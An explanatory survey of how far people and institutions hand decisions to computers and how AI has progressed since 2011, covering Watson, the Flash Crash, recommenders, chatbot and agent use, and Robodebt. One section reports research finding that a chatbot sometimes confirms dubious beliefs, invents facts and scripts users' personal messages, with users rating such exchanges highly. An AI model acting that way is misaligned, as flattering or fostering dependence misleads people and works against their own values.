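# Dependence on computers in daily life, and the pace of AI progress since 2011

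## What is being compared, and where did things stand in 2011?

Dependence on computers and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are separate subjects, but they are often mentioned together in the claim that people leave more and more to machines while the machines improve faster and faster. The first part of the claim is that people and institutions now leave to computers decisions they once made themselves. The second part is about how fast the technology improves, rather than how good it is. The comparison usually reaches back about fifteen years, so 2011 is a natural baseline.

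Each claim can hold without the other. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a fixed scoring formula hands over thousands of decisions a year, even though the formula may be decades old. Chess programs have become far stronger since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but tournament players still choose their own moves. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, as does a third claim, that better AI leads people to hand over more decisions.

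### Handover and dependence

People use "handing over a decision" for different arrangements. A driver crossing a city might check a screen that shows where traffic is heavy. The screen *informs* her, and she works out the route. A navigation app *recommends* a route, which she can turn down. Both are decision support, meaning information or a recommendation that a human may accept or reject. If she takes a driverless taxi instead, the software *decides* which streets to take. That is an automated decision, in which a computer system fixes the outcome for a person or organisation without a human judging the case.

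The line between recommending and deciding can blur. A driver who has followed a navigation app's every spoken turn for years, without once looking at the alternatives, can still reject its route, but that power is mainly nominal. Telling whether she still judges the route requires observing what she does with the app's recommendations, since its design alone can't show this.

Use, delegation and dependence describe how the driver relates to the app. She *uses* it whenever she opens it, even just to see where a street is. She *delegates* when she lets it choose or act for her, rather than asking it for information. She is *dependent* on it if she would do markedly worse without it, and not only because she had lost the benefit it added.

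To illustrate that last condition, suppose the trip took her 40 minutes before she had the app and takes 30 with it, and one morning the app fails. If she arrives in 40 minutes, she has lost only the 10 minutes the app saved her. If she now needs an hour, she has become dependent. She may have forgotten her way around, which is an example of deskilling, the loss of an ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken it over. Or her skill may be intact but her surroundings may have changed, so that she has no paper map in the car and no shop nearby sells one.

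Usage figures don't measure dependence. A taxi driver who follows a navigation app on every trip may know the city by heart, while a visitor who only glances at the app may be lost without it. Finding out who is dependent requires taking the system away or waiting until it breaks.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose the best AI system scores 10 points on some test in 2011, 20 in 2016 and 40 in 2021. The *level* in 2021 is 40. The *rate* of progress is the gain per year, which is 2 points from 2011 to 2016 and 4 points from 2016 to 2021. The rate rose, so progress *accelerated*. If the 2021 score had been 30, it would still have been a record, but the rate would have stayed at 2 points a year. Saying that today's systems are far better than those of 2011 describes a change in level, which steady progress would also produce.

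But an observer who counts doublings instead of points sees a constant rate in the same scores, because going from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40 are both doublings in five years. Neither observer is mistaken, so a claim of acceleration means little until its author names the scale. Much of the disagreement over whether AI has sped up comes from the choice of scale.

### AI in 2011

The most famous AI system of 2011 was Watson, which IBM built to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two outstanding champions in the show's history. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, dates the match to 14 January 2011; it aired a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

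*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had described the machinery a few months earlier. Watson analysed the clue, split it into parts where that helped, and searched its stored texts for possible answers. Many separate algorithms then scored the evidence for each answer, based on things like whether it was the right type of thing, whether places and dates fitted, or how closely a passage matched the clue. A statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, combined the scores into a single confidence figure, which Watson used to decide whether to buzz. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia had the better simple search scores, because a border dispute had put Bolivia and Chile in the news together. The geographical evidence pointed to Argentina, which Watson correctly chose.

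Watson's laboratory results are better evidence of its ability than its televised scores, since two games with large bets depend a good deal on luck, as Ferrucci's team warned. IBM's previous question-answering system got 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right. By 2010 Watson was attempting about 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right. Winning human players typically got 85% to 95% right, but only on the 40% to 50% of clues for which they beat their rivals to the buzzer, so the comparison is rough. The team also reported that progress had slowed in recent months because the remaining errors were either very hard or highly specialised.

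Building Watson took a core team of about 20 researchers three years. A single processor needed two hours to answer one question, so the team spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds. Watson had no connection to the web. It could also make bad mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" in the category "US Cities", though with low confidence.

Watson made automated decisions during the game, since nobody vetted its answers before it buzzed. Nobody had yet handed it any decisions outside the studio. For business, Ferrucci and colleagues had the more modest aim of supporting professionals who make decisions in fields such as health care and regulatory compliance. In 2011, then, AI's showpiece performed strikingly well at one task, but people had handed very few decisions over to it.

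Siri, Apple's voice assistant, reached ordinary customers with the iPhone 4S, which Apple (2011) announced on 4 October and put on sale ten days later. Apple released Siri as a beta, or unfinished version, in English, French and German. It said Siri could handle tasks such as making calls, sending messages, setting reminders, scheduling meetings, searching the web, finding local businesses and giving directions. A user who asked about needing an umbrella at the weekend would get information in the form of a weather forecast. A user who told Siri to send a message delegated an action, but a small one, having already decided what to send and to whom. The source is a sales announcement, so it is good evidence of what Apple offered but doesn't show how often Siri worked.

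Computers were weaker still at recognising what is in a picture. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave clues that relied on images or sound out of Watson's match. Most image-recognition programs of the time used statistical methods to sort pictures by features that engineers had designed by hand, such as patterns of edges. Deep learning, in which neural networks of many layers learn the features from examples, did not break through in ImageNet, the field's main contest, until 2012. The 2011 baseline therefore falls just before the rise of deep learning, which is behind most of today's AI.

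### Phones and markets in 2011

Carrying a route app requires a smartphone, and most American adults did not have one in 2011. Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*, the center's first separate measurement of smartphone ownership, found that 35% of adults owned one in May 2011, while 83% had a mobile phone of some kind. Boulton (2011) reported in *Android Smartphones Used by 35% of U.S. Users* that the survey reached 2,277 adults.

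The figure depends somewhat on the definition. Because 14% of mobile owners could not say whether their phone was a smartphone, Pew counted anyone who either called their phone a smartphone or named a smartphone system such as Android. If Pew had counted only people who called their phone a smartphone, the share of all adults would have been about 27%. Ownership varied widely by age and income. Among people aged 25 to 34, 58% had a smartphone, compared with about one in ten of those over 65. Roughly three quarters of the highest earners had one, compared with a fifth of the lowest.

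Owning a smartphone is very different from depending on it, but ownership limits how many people can depend on a smartphone of their own. Around two thirds of American adults had no smartphone in 2011, though they may well have depended on other computers, in the car or at the bank.

Some institutions had gone much further, most clearly in share trading. In January 2010 the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), opened a review of how the market worked. SEC (2010) described a shift from people shouting on exchange floors to advanced computer technology, and from trading in seconds to trading in microseconds. At an SEC roundtable that June, a speaker cited estimates that high-frequency traders, professional firms that make very large numbers of trades a day on their own account, were responsible for at least half of trading volume. The speaker added that estimates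 varied widely and that the term had no settled definition.

On 6 May 2010 this market fell and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Investors were worried about Greece's finances that afternoon, and one trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' findings, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold the contracts as one block, passed the job to a broker or managed it personally. The trader instead chose a program that would sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

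Such a rule can go wrong. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If alarm then pushes the volume to 200,000, the program sells 18,000, even if the price is collapsing. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes before rebounding, according to the regulators' summary quoted by TraderPlanet, a website for traders.

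It is less clear how much blame the program deserves. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the CFTC, the futures regulator, insisted that there was "no one culprit" and noted that buyers were already scarce when an order worth over $4 billion arrived. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. Using records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before, they also found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. On that evidence, the high-frequency programs did not malfunction but kept trading as they did on other days, in conditions where that made matters worse.

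A person decided to sell and how much, and a program set the timing and speed. The program needed no advance in AI because it followed a percentage rule. The trader had other ways to sell, so the episode does not show that the trader depended on the program. The Flash Crash shows the harm done when automated trading misfires, but not how well a market would cope if the automation were removed.

### What observers said at the time

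Talk of growing dependence on computers was already common. In *How algorithms shape our world*, a July 2011 talk, the game developer Kevin Slavin described algorithms as the mathematics "that computers use to decide stuff" (Slavin, 2011). He argued that algorithms had begun to shape the world instead of merely describing it, and that people were writing programs they could no longer read. TED, which hosted the talk, advertised it by asking when people who depend on algorithms for daily decisions start to lose control.

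Slavin told the audience that nobody had ordered the Flash Crash and that nobody could agree on what had happened. Nobody did order a crash, but regulators had published their findings the previous September, and CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* begins its account with a trader who ordered a sale. Slavin also credited Netflix's algorithm with determining 60% of the films that customers rented. Netflix recommended those films and the customers chose them, so the figure, even if right, measures the influence of decision support. His stronger example was an out-of-print book about flies on Amazon, whose price rose from $1.7 million to $23.6 million within hours while nobody was buying or selling it. He attributed the rise to pricing algorithms locked in a loop with no human supervision, which would make it a fully automated decision.

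The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011) that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, from bookselling to national defence. He disclosed that his firm owned shares in several of the companies he praised.

The economist W. Brian Arthur focused more on processes than on companies. In *The second economy*, published in McKinsey Quarterly in October 2011, he argued that business once done between people now ran between computers, in a domain that humans design but do not directly run. At the airport, passengers put a card into a machine instead of handing paper tickets to a clerk. In the three or four seconds before the boarding pass appeared, computers checked the flight, the passenger's travel history and the security lists. At the port of Rotterdam, radio-tag scanners had replaced people with clipboards, and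 the systems linked to them dispatched freight and rerouted it if necessary. Computers were making large numbers of such decisions, most of which needed only databases, sensors and networks. Arthur did not measure what share of decisions had moved to computers. He also thought that police, teachers and doctors remained because their work still called for human judgement.

All three men wrote mainly about how far software had spread, and none of them tested what would happen without it. Andreessen came closest when he remarked in passing that the days when enthusiasts could repair their own cars were long past, mainly because of the amount of software inside.

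## How many personal decisions now pass through computers?

Nobody counts how many personal decisions pass through computers. Companies and pollsters measure use instead, such as hours watched, messages sent, or people who have asked a chatbot about a rash. How much we can learn about decisions from these counts depends on how much of each decision people keep for themselves. Someone who picks a film from a list ranked by software keeps most of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a film can still ignore the advice. Someone who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, to book two seats for tonight may never see the alternatives. There is plenty of data on the use of ranked lists and chatbot advice, but little on agents.

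### Choosing from a list that software has ordered

Such lists come from a recommender system, software that picks a few items from a very large stock and ranks them. Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), explained YouTube's version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. One neural network uses what a user has watched and searched for to narrow millions of videos to a few hundred, mostly ones that suit people with similar histories. A second network scores these using much more detail, such as how often the user has watched that channel before, and the page lists them from the highest score to the lowest.

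The score estimates how long the user will watch. Suppose a video with a lurid title has a 30% chance of a click but holds people for only two minutes. It brings an average of 0.6 minutes of viewing each time the site shows it. A documentary with a 10% chance of a click that holds people for 12 minutes brings 1.2 minutes, so it ranks higher. Ranking by clicks would reverse the order, and the engineers avoided it because it favored misleading titles. The company chooses which measure to rank by, and what the user then watches or skips becomes training data for later lists. YouTube has changed its system since 2016, but narrowing the stock and then scoring what is left is still a common design.

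No human reviews the order in which videos appear on a user's screen, so the ordering is an automated decision. The user still chooses what to watch, and the list serves as decision support for that choice. Autoplay blurs this distinction because the next video starts unless the user stops it.

Two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. In January 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's head of product, said that recommendations drove over 70% of viewing time there. Both figures are old, and both come from companies describing their own products. They also include videos that viewers would have found without a recommendation. For example, a fan who opens Netflix to watch the new season of a favourite series and finds it in the top row adds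 to the 80%, so the share of viewing that the recommender changed is presumably smaller.

Navigation apps also rank options, though a driver usually sees one route already selected. Pew reported in 2015 that 67% of American smartphone owners at least occasionally used their phone for turn-by-turn directions while driving, and 31% did so frequently. Those figures don't measure how often drivers took the suggested route.

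The best evidence on couples is about where they met. In *Disintermediating Your Friends*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) used a national survey and found that 39% of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online, up from 22% in 2009. "Online" includes social networks and chat rooms as well as dating apps. On an app, the software chooses which profiles to show, but the users decide whether to reply. The share is much lower among all existing couples, because many met before the apps existed. A 2022 Pew survey found that one in ten partnered adults had met their partner through a dating site or app.

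### Asking for advice

Search engines used to return little more than an ordered list of pages. Many now put an AI-written summary above it, and a reader who stops there lets the software decide which pages matter and what to conclude from them. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of American adults read these summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

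The same survey, of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, is the best recent measure of chatbot use in the United States. In it, 49% of adults said they use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in August 2024. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The 2024 question also counted people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change in wording is more likely to understate the rise than to exaggerate it.

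About 24% of adults use a chatbot daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly, while 51% don't use one at all. Chatbot use is 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 or over. The most common use is looking for information, which 42% of all adults do, and 38% of employed people use chatbots for work tasks. One in five adults gets medical advice from a chatbot, the same share gets diet and fitness information, and one in ten seeks emotional support or advice.

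Pollsters have come closest to asking about decisions in their questions on health. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March 2026. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, compared with 80% who had asked a professional and 68% who had used a search engine. 16% of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama, told AP that she regularly consults ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on whether to take time off for an appointment or simply monitor an ailment (*Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026).

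KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. The others did not necessarily let the chatbot decide, since a person whose cough cleared up had no reason to go. Among adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up, about twice the share among older people. Of those who had used AI for health advice, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and for some of them the alternative may have been no advice at all.

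In May 2026 KFF asked 2,480 adults how often they use AI tools to find health information and advice, repeating a question from June 2024. The share doing so at least once a week had risen from 13% to 20%, and the share who never did had fallen from 63% to 41%. This series is short, but its trend is in the same direction as Pew's.

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the messages themselves in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so they had access that outsiders lack. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. They excluded users who said they were under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

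No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then sorted each message into categories the researchers had defined. The model also received the ten preceding messages, because a request for "10 more" is unclear on its own. To check the labelling, the team compared the model's labels with those of humans on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

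In one classification, Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by what the user wanted. *Asking* means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions, for example about what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a redrafted email or a piece of code. *Expressing* covers messages that do neither, such as a greeting. They classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Among messages about work, 56% were doing and 35% were asking.

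The researchers also found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages grew from 213 million a day to 716 million, while other messages grew from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The earliest users shifted in much the same way as later ones, so new kinds of user do not explain the change. The figures understate use at work because they exclude business accounts and because many programmers now reach the same models through other software.

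A person who asks what to look for in a health plan must still pick the plan, so asking for advice is different from delegating the decision. Chatterji and colleagues interpret their results similarly, arguing that ChatGPT is valuable largely because it supports decisions.

Neither the 49% nor the 40% is a share of decisions. The labels describe messages and don't record what the user did next. A user who accepts every answer without question has a choice in name only, like the driver who follows every spoken turn. *Doing* messages don't always hand over a decision either. In about two thirds of writing requests, the user asks ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text they supplied, and they have usually decided what to say by then.

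### Letting software do the task

Anthropic's *Economic Index* (2025) separates conversations in which users work through a task with its chatbot, Claude, from those in which Claude does most of the task. In the most automated kind, which Anthropic calls "directive", the user gives Claude a whole task and expects a finished result with little back and forth. Directive conversations rose from 27% of the total around the start of 2025 to 39% in August. By then, conversations that automated a task outnumbered collaborative ones by 49% to 47%.

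The rise in automated conversations did not continue steadily. Anthropic classified 45% of conversations as automated and 52% as collaborative for November 2025. These figures are also hard to apply to personal decisions, because a large share of Claude's users write software. A programmer who has Claude write a complete function has delegated a task, but not a personal decision.

Agents can go further because they act on websites. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a browser, in January 2025, and the search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, that July. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang et al., 2025), a study carried out with Perplexity, classified what people asked the company's agent to do. Personal matters made up 55% of requests, professional ones 30% and educational ones 16%. The two largest specific subjects, coursework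 and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. A shopping request may only ask for a comparison of products, so even these figures don't show how many purchases people made through the agent. The users were also early adopters who had chosen an AI browser, so their habits are weak evidence of what the general public does.

When an agent buys something, its choice can depend on things the shopper would not care about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had leading models shop in a mock online store and varied the position, price and labels of the products. Moving a product on the page changed how often the models chose it, and different models favoured different products, so what a shopper gets depends partly on which model makes the purchase.

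Household devices are an older and more modest example. Gottfried and colleagues found that 11% of American adults have an AI thermostat that learns the household's pattern of heating and cooling and adjusts the temperature automatically, and 13% have a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room. These devices make decisions all day, nearly all of them trivial. Those decisions may well outnumber all the ones people have so far left to shopping agents, so counting decisions is a poor way to judge how much people have handed over to computers.

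### Leaving personal judgements to a chatbot

The stakes are higher when people ask a chatbot to run a relationship or tell them who is in the right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Claude conversations for cases where users handed over judgements or decisions in ways that could harm them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

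They looked for it in three forms. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant confirms dubious beliefs or invents facts. Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Action distortion potential arises when the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant, such as what to write to that partner.

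The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the action scale, asking whether to send a message now is mild. A pattern of asking what to do and handing over some significant decisions is moderate. Handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts a severe case rated as moderate as a success.

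Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, and rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

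Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, emojis included, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. They came back for the next message, sometimes through 100 or more exchanges. Some regretted this. In one group of about 50 instances, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many said afterwards that the words had not felt like their own.

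The researchers detected such regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Both rates are probably too low, because people who later regret a message have little reason to tell Claude.

The study counts only risky handovers on one company's chatbot in a single week, so none of these rates measures delegation in general. Someone who lets Claude plan a week of meals and enjoys them does not count, because nothing about the arrangement conflicts with her values. By the same definition, people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation have lost a skill but are not disempowered.

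To study the trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary chats. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal subjects made up a growing share of the sample, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the changing mix of subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

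It is still uncertain whether people began to hand over more decisions, because the users who rate conversations may have changed. For instance, as models fail less often at simple tasks, fewer people may leave a thumbs down for a failure, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample. New Claude models came out at about the time of the rise, but the increase was spread over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

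Users seem to like these exchanges at the time, giving a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values. Training models on quick ratings alone could therefore encourage handovers that some users later regret.

### What can be compared with 2011

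There is hardly any earlier chatbot use to compare with. Siri went on sale in October 2011 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so almost all of the 49% is new. People's behavior has changed, but the 49% doesn't measure the change in how many decisions they leave to computers, because much of what they now ask a chatbot they once typed into a search engine. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told AP that he sees AI tools as a better way into web search.

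Data on directions and dating go back further. Pew's May 2011 survey found that 35% of adults had a smartphone and that 23% of all adults used a phone to get directions or recommendations based on where they were. By February 2012, 41% did, so this kind of reliance was growing very fast a decade before chatbots. The share of couples meeting online also rose before chatbots, from 22% in 2009 to 39% in 2017.

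The Netflix figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. Slavin claimed in 2011 that the company's algorithm determined 60% of film rentals, while the 2015 figure of 80% refers to hours of streaming. A viewer who streams one recommended series for 20 hours therefore counts far more in the later figure than a customer who rented one recommended film did in the earlier one.

Asking people how often they interact with AI does not settle the matter either. In February 2026, 36% of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they did so at least several times a day. These answers are only impressions, and the series begins only in December 2022, when the figure was 28%. By February 2024 it had fallen to 22%, although more people were using ChatGPT by then. The drop probably reflects a change in what Americans counted as AI after chatbots arrived, rather than a real decline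 in how often they encountered it.

Many people now take "AI" to mean chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, and only 3% named search engines. Gallup's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (2025) covered six familiar products that use AI, including navigation apps, streaming services and shopping websites. Nearly everyone had used at least one in the past week, yet almost two thirds did not realise that they had used AI. Streaming lists and satellite navigation already existed in 2011, when few people would have called them AI. Some of the reported growth in contact with AI therefore comes from people noticing it more, and the recommenders that have been arranging people's choices for longest are the easiest to overlook.

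## How far do institutions let automated systems decide?

A bank's refusal of a loan affects the applicant whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, whereas a viewer can ignore a film recommendation. Banks, employers, insurers and government offices make many such decisions, so they have good reason to automate them. How far they have done so depends on what staff still do after the software produces a result.

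### One loan application, step by step

Suppose Maria applies to an online bank for a €10,000 loan. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical. The bank takes her income and debts from the application form and her repayment history from a credit agency. A statistical model fitted to past borrowers estimates how likely she is to default. In logistic regression, a common model for this, each fact about her adds to or subtracts from a total, *z*, and the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z). Maria's total is −2, which gives a probability of about 12%.

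The bank then compares this figure with a threshold. If it earns €600 on a loan that is repaid and loses €5,400 on one that isn't, its expected profit at default probability *p* is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p. This is zero when *p* is 10%, so the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Maria gets an automatic refusal notice that gives the main reason, a missed payment on her record.

People can intervene at several points. Before Maria applies, staff choose the data, the model and the threshold for all applicants at once, without knowing anything about her. The bank might send borderline cases, say those between 8% and 11%, to a loan officer. Maria falls just outside that band, so her refusal is an automated decision that no human reviews. Her last chance is to appeal. If she can show that the missed payment was someone else's, removing it lowers her total to −2.7 and her probability of default to about 6%,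 and she gets the loan.

If a loan officer had to confirm every refusal, the score would become decision support. But Maria would be no better off if the officer confirmed them all without reading them.

### What the counts cover

The US government publishes one of the fullest official lists of what its agencies do with AI. It began with a 2020 executive order and leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023.

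Reports of the rise in federal AI uses since 2024 vary from 69% to 105% because the 2024 total changed. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), compiled by the White House budget office (OMB), listed 1,757 uses on 17 December 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the later total as 2,133. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compared the 2025 figure of 3,611 with the earlier count, and so reported that uses had more than doubled.

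Even the 69% rise is partly due to a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, rather than what it did (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the rise is about 51%. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, offers a somewhat better comparison because it follows the same 11 agencies. Their reported uses went from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, though they too were still learning what to report.

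A "use" in these lists is a tool or project, which might decide many cases or none. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still pilots or earlier. The 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact" in 2025, about 12% of the total, bear most directly on decisions. The comparable category in 2024 had 351 uses, but it covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, while the 2025 category covers only AI that is the "principal basis" for one.

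Brookings found that 32 uses lost their high-risk label between the two years, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine because AI often informs a human within a larger process. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards, such as testing and appeals.

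Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must submit a statement of reasons to a European Commission database and state how far the decision was automated. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) covers 156 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first two months. The platforms marked 61% of the decisions as fully automated, 31% as partly automated and 8% as not automated.

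In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion decisions over six months, 43% of them fully automated. The newer figure covers 367 platforms of all kinds, so it is not evidence of a fall. Maynard, who regrouped the records on a personal website, found that Google Shopping alone supplies the large majority of statements, nearly all about product listings. When one company files that many, a change in its labels can shift the overall share even if no platform changes how it decides.

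Following the same eight platforms does not solve the problem, because they label their decisions inconsistently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram had marked none as fully automated, although their own transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X had marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported taking almost all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. TikTok's labels are more consistent with its reports. It marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated in late 2025 and the vast majority in 2023, so its practice has probably not changed much.

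The volume of moderation decisions helps explain why TikTok automates them. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, counted 235 million TikTok statements about such decisions in four months, while the company reported 5,827 human moderators. Without automation, each moderator would have needed to make more than 300 of those decisions a day, without a day off, as well as check the posts that turned out to be fine.

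According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed internally. This figure includes decisions made by humans, and people presumably appeal when they think they have a case, so it doesn't measure the error rate of automated decisions.

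The platforms' own accuracy figures can also be misleading. Facebook reported to the EU that its automated moderation was 100% accurate, after rounding, but caught only 52% of violations. Both can be true when violations are rare. If 10 posts in 100,000 break the rules, a system that finds five of them and flags nothing else classifies 99,995 posts correctly.

Surveys of hiring and insurance count the organisations that use AI, not the people it turns down. SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, found in its *2025 Talent Trends* survey that 43% of organisations used AI for personnel tasks, up from 26% in 2024. That measure treats an employer whose staff draft job adverts with a chatbot the same as one whose software rejects applicants. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of US state regulators, reported in 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed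 used AI or machine learning. For welfare, the US list includes 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing, just over half of the agency's total, but doesn't give the number of claims they affect.

None of these series reaches back to 2011. The US lists and the EU database began in the 2020s, so they can't measure how much more institutions automate now than in 2011. GAO's figures for a fixed group of agencies and TikTok's labels are the most comparable over time, but they cover only two or three years.

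### Robodebt

Automated decisions can do large-scale harm without advanced AI, as they did in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. To compare the two, the system often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

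A hypothetical example shows the error. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives the full benefit of A$500. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. Her annual income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights.

The system therefore treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. It cuts her entitlement by half of A$300, or A$150, for each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. This produces a "debt" of A$1,950, although she owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

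A recipient could dispute the figure with payslips, but the scheme checked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone who received a notice in 2016 might need payslips from a job that ended five years earlier.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. It then stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone and, in 2020, reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to a summary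 of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme.

That commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023) and referred several people for possible prosecution. In her preface, Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

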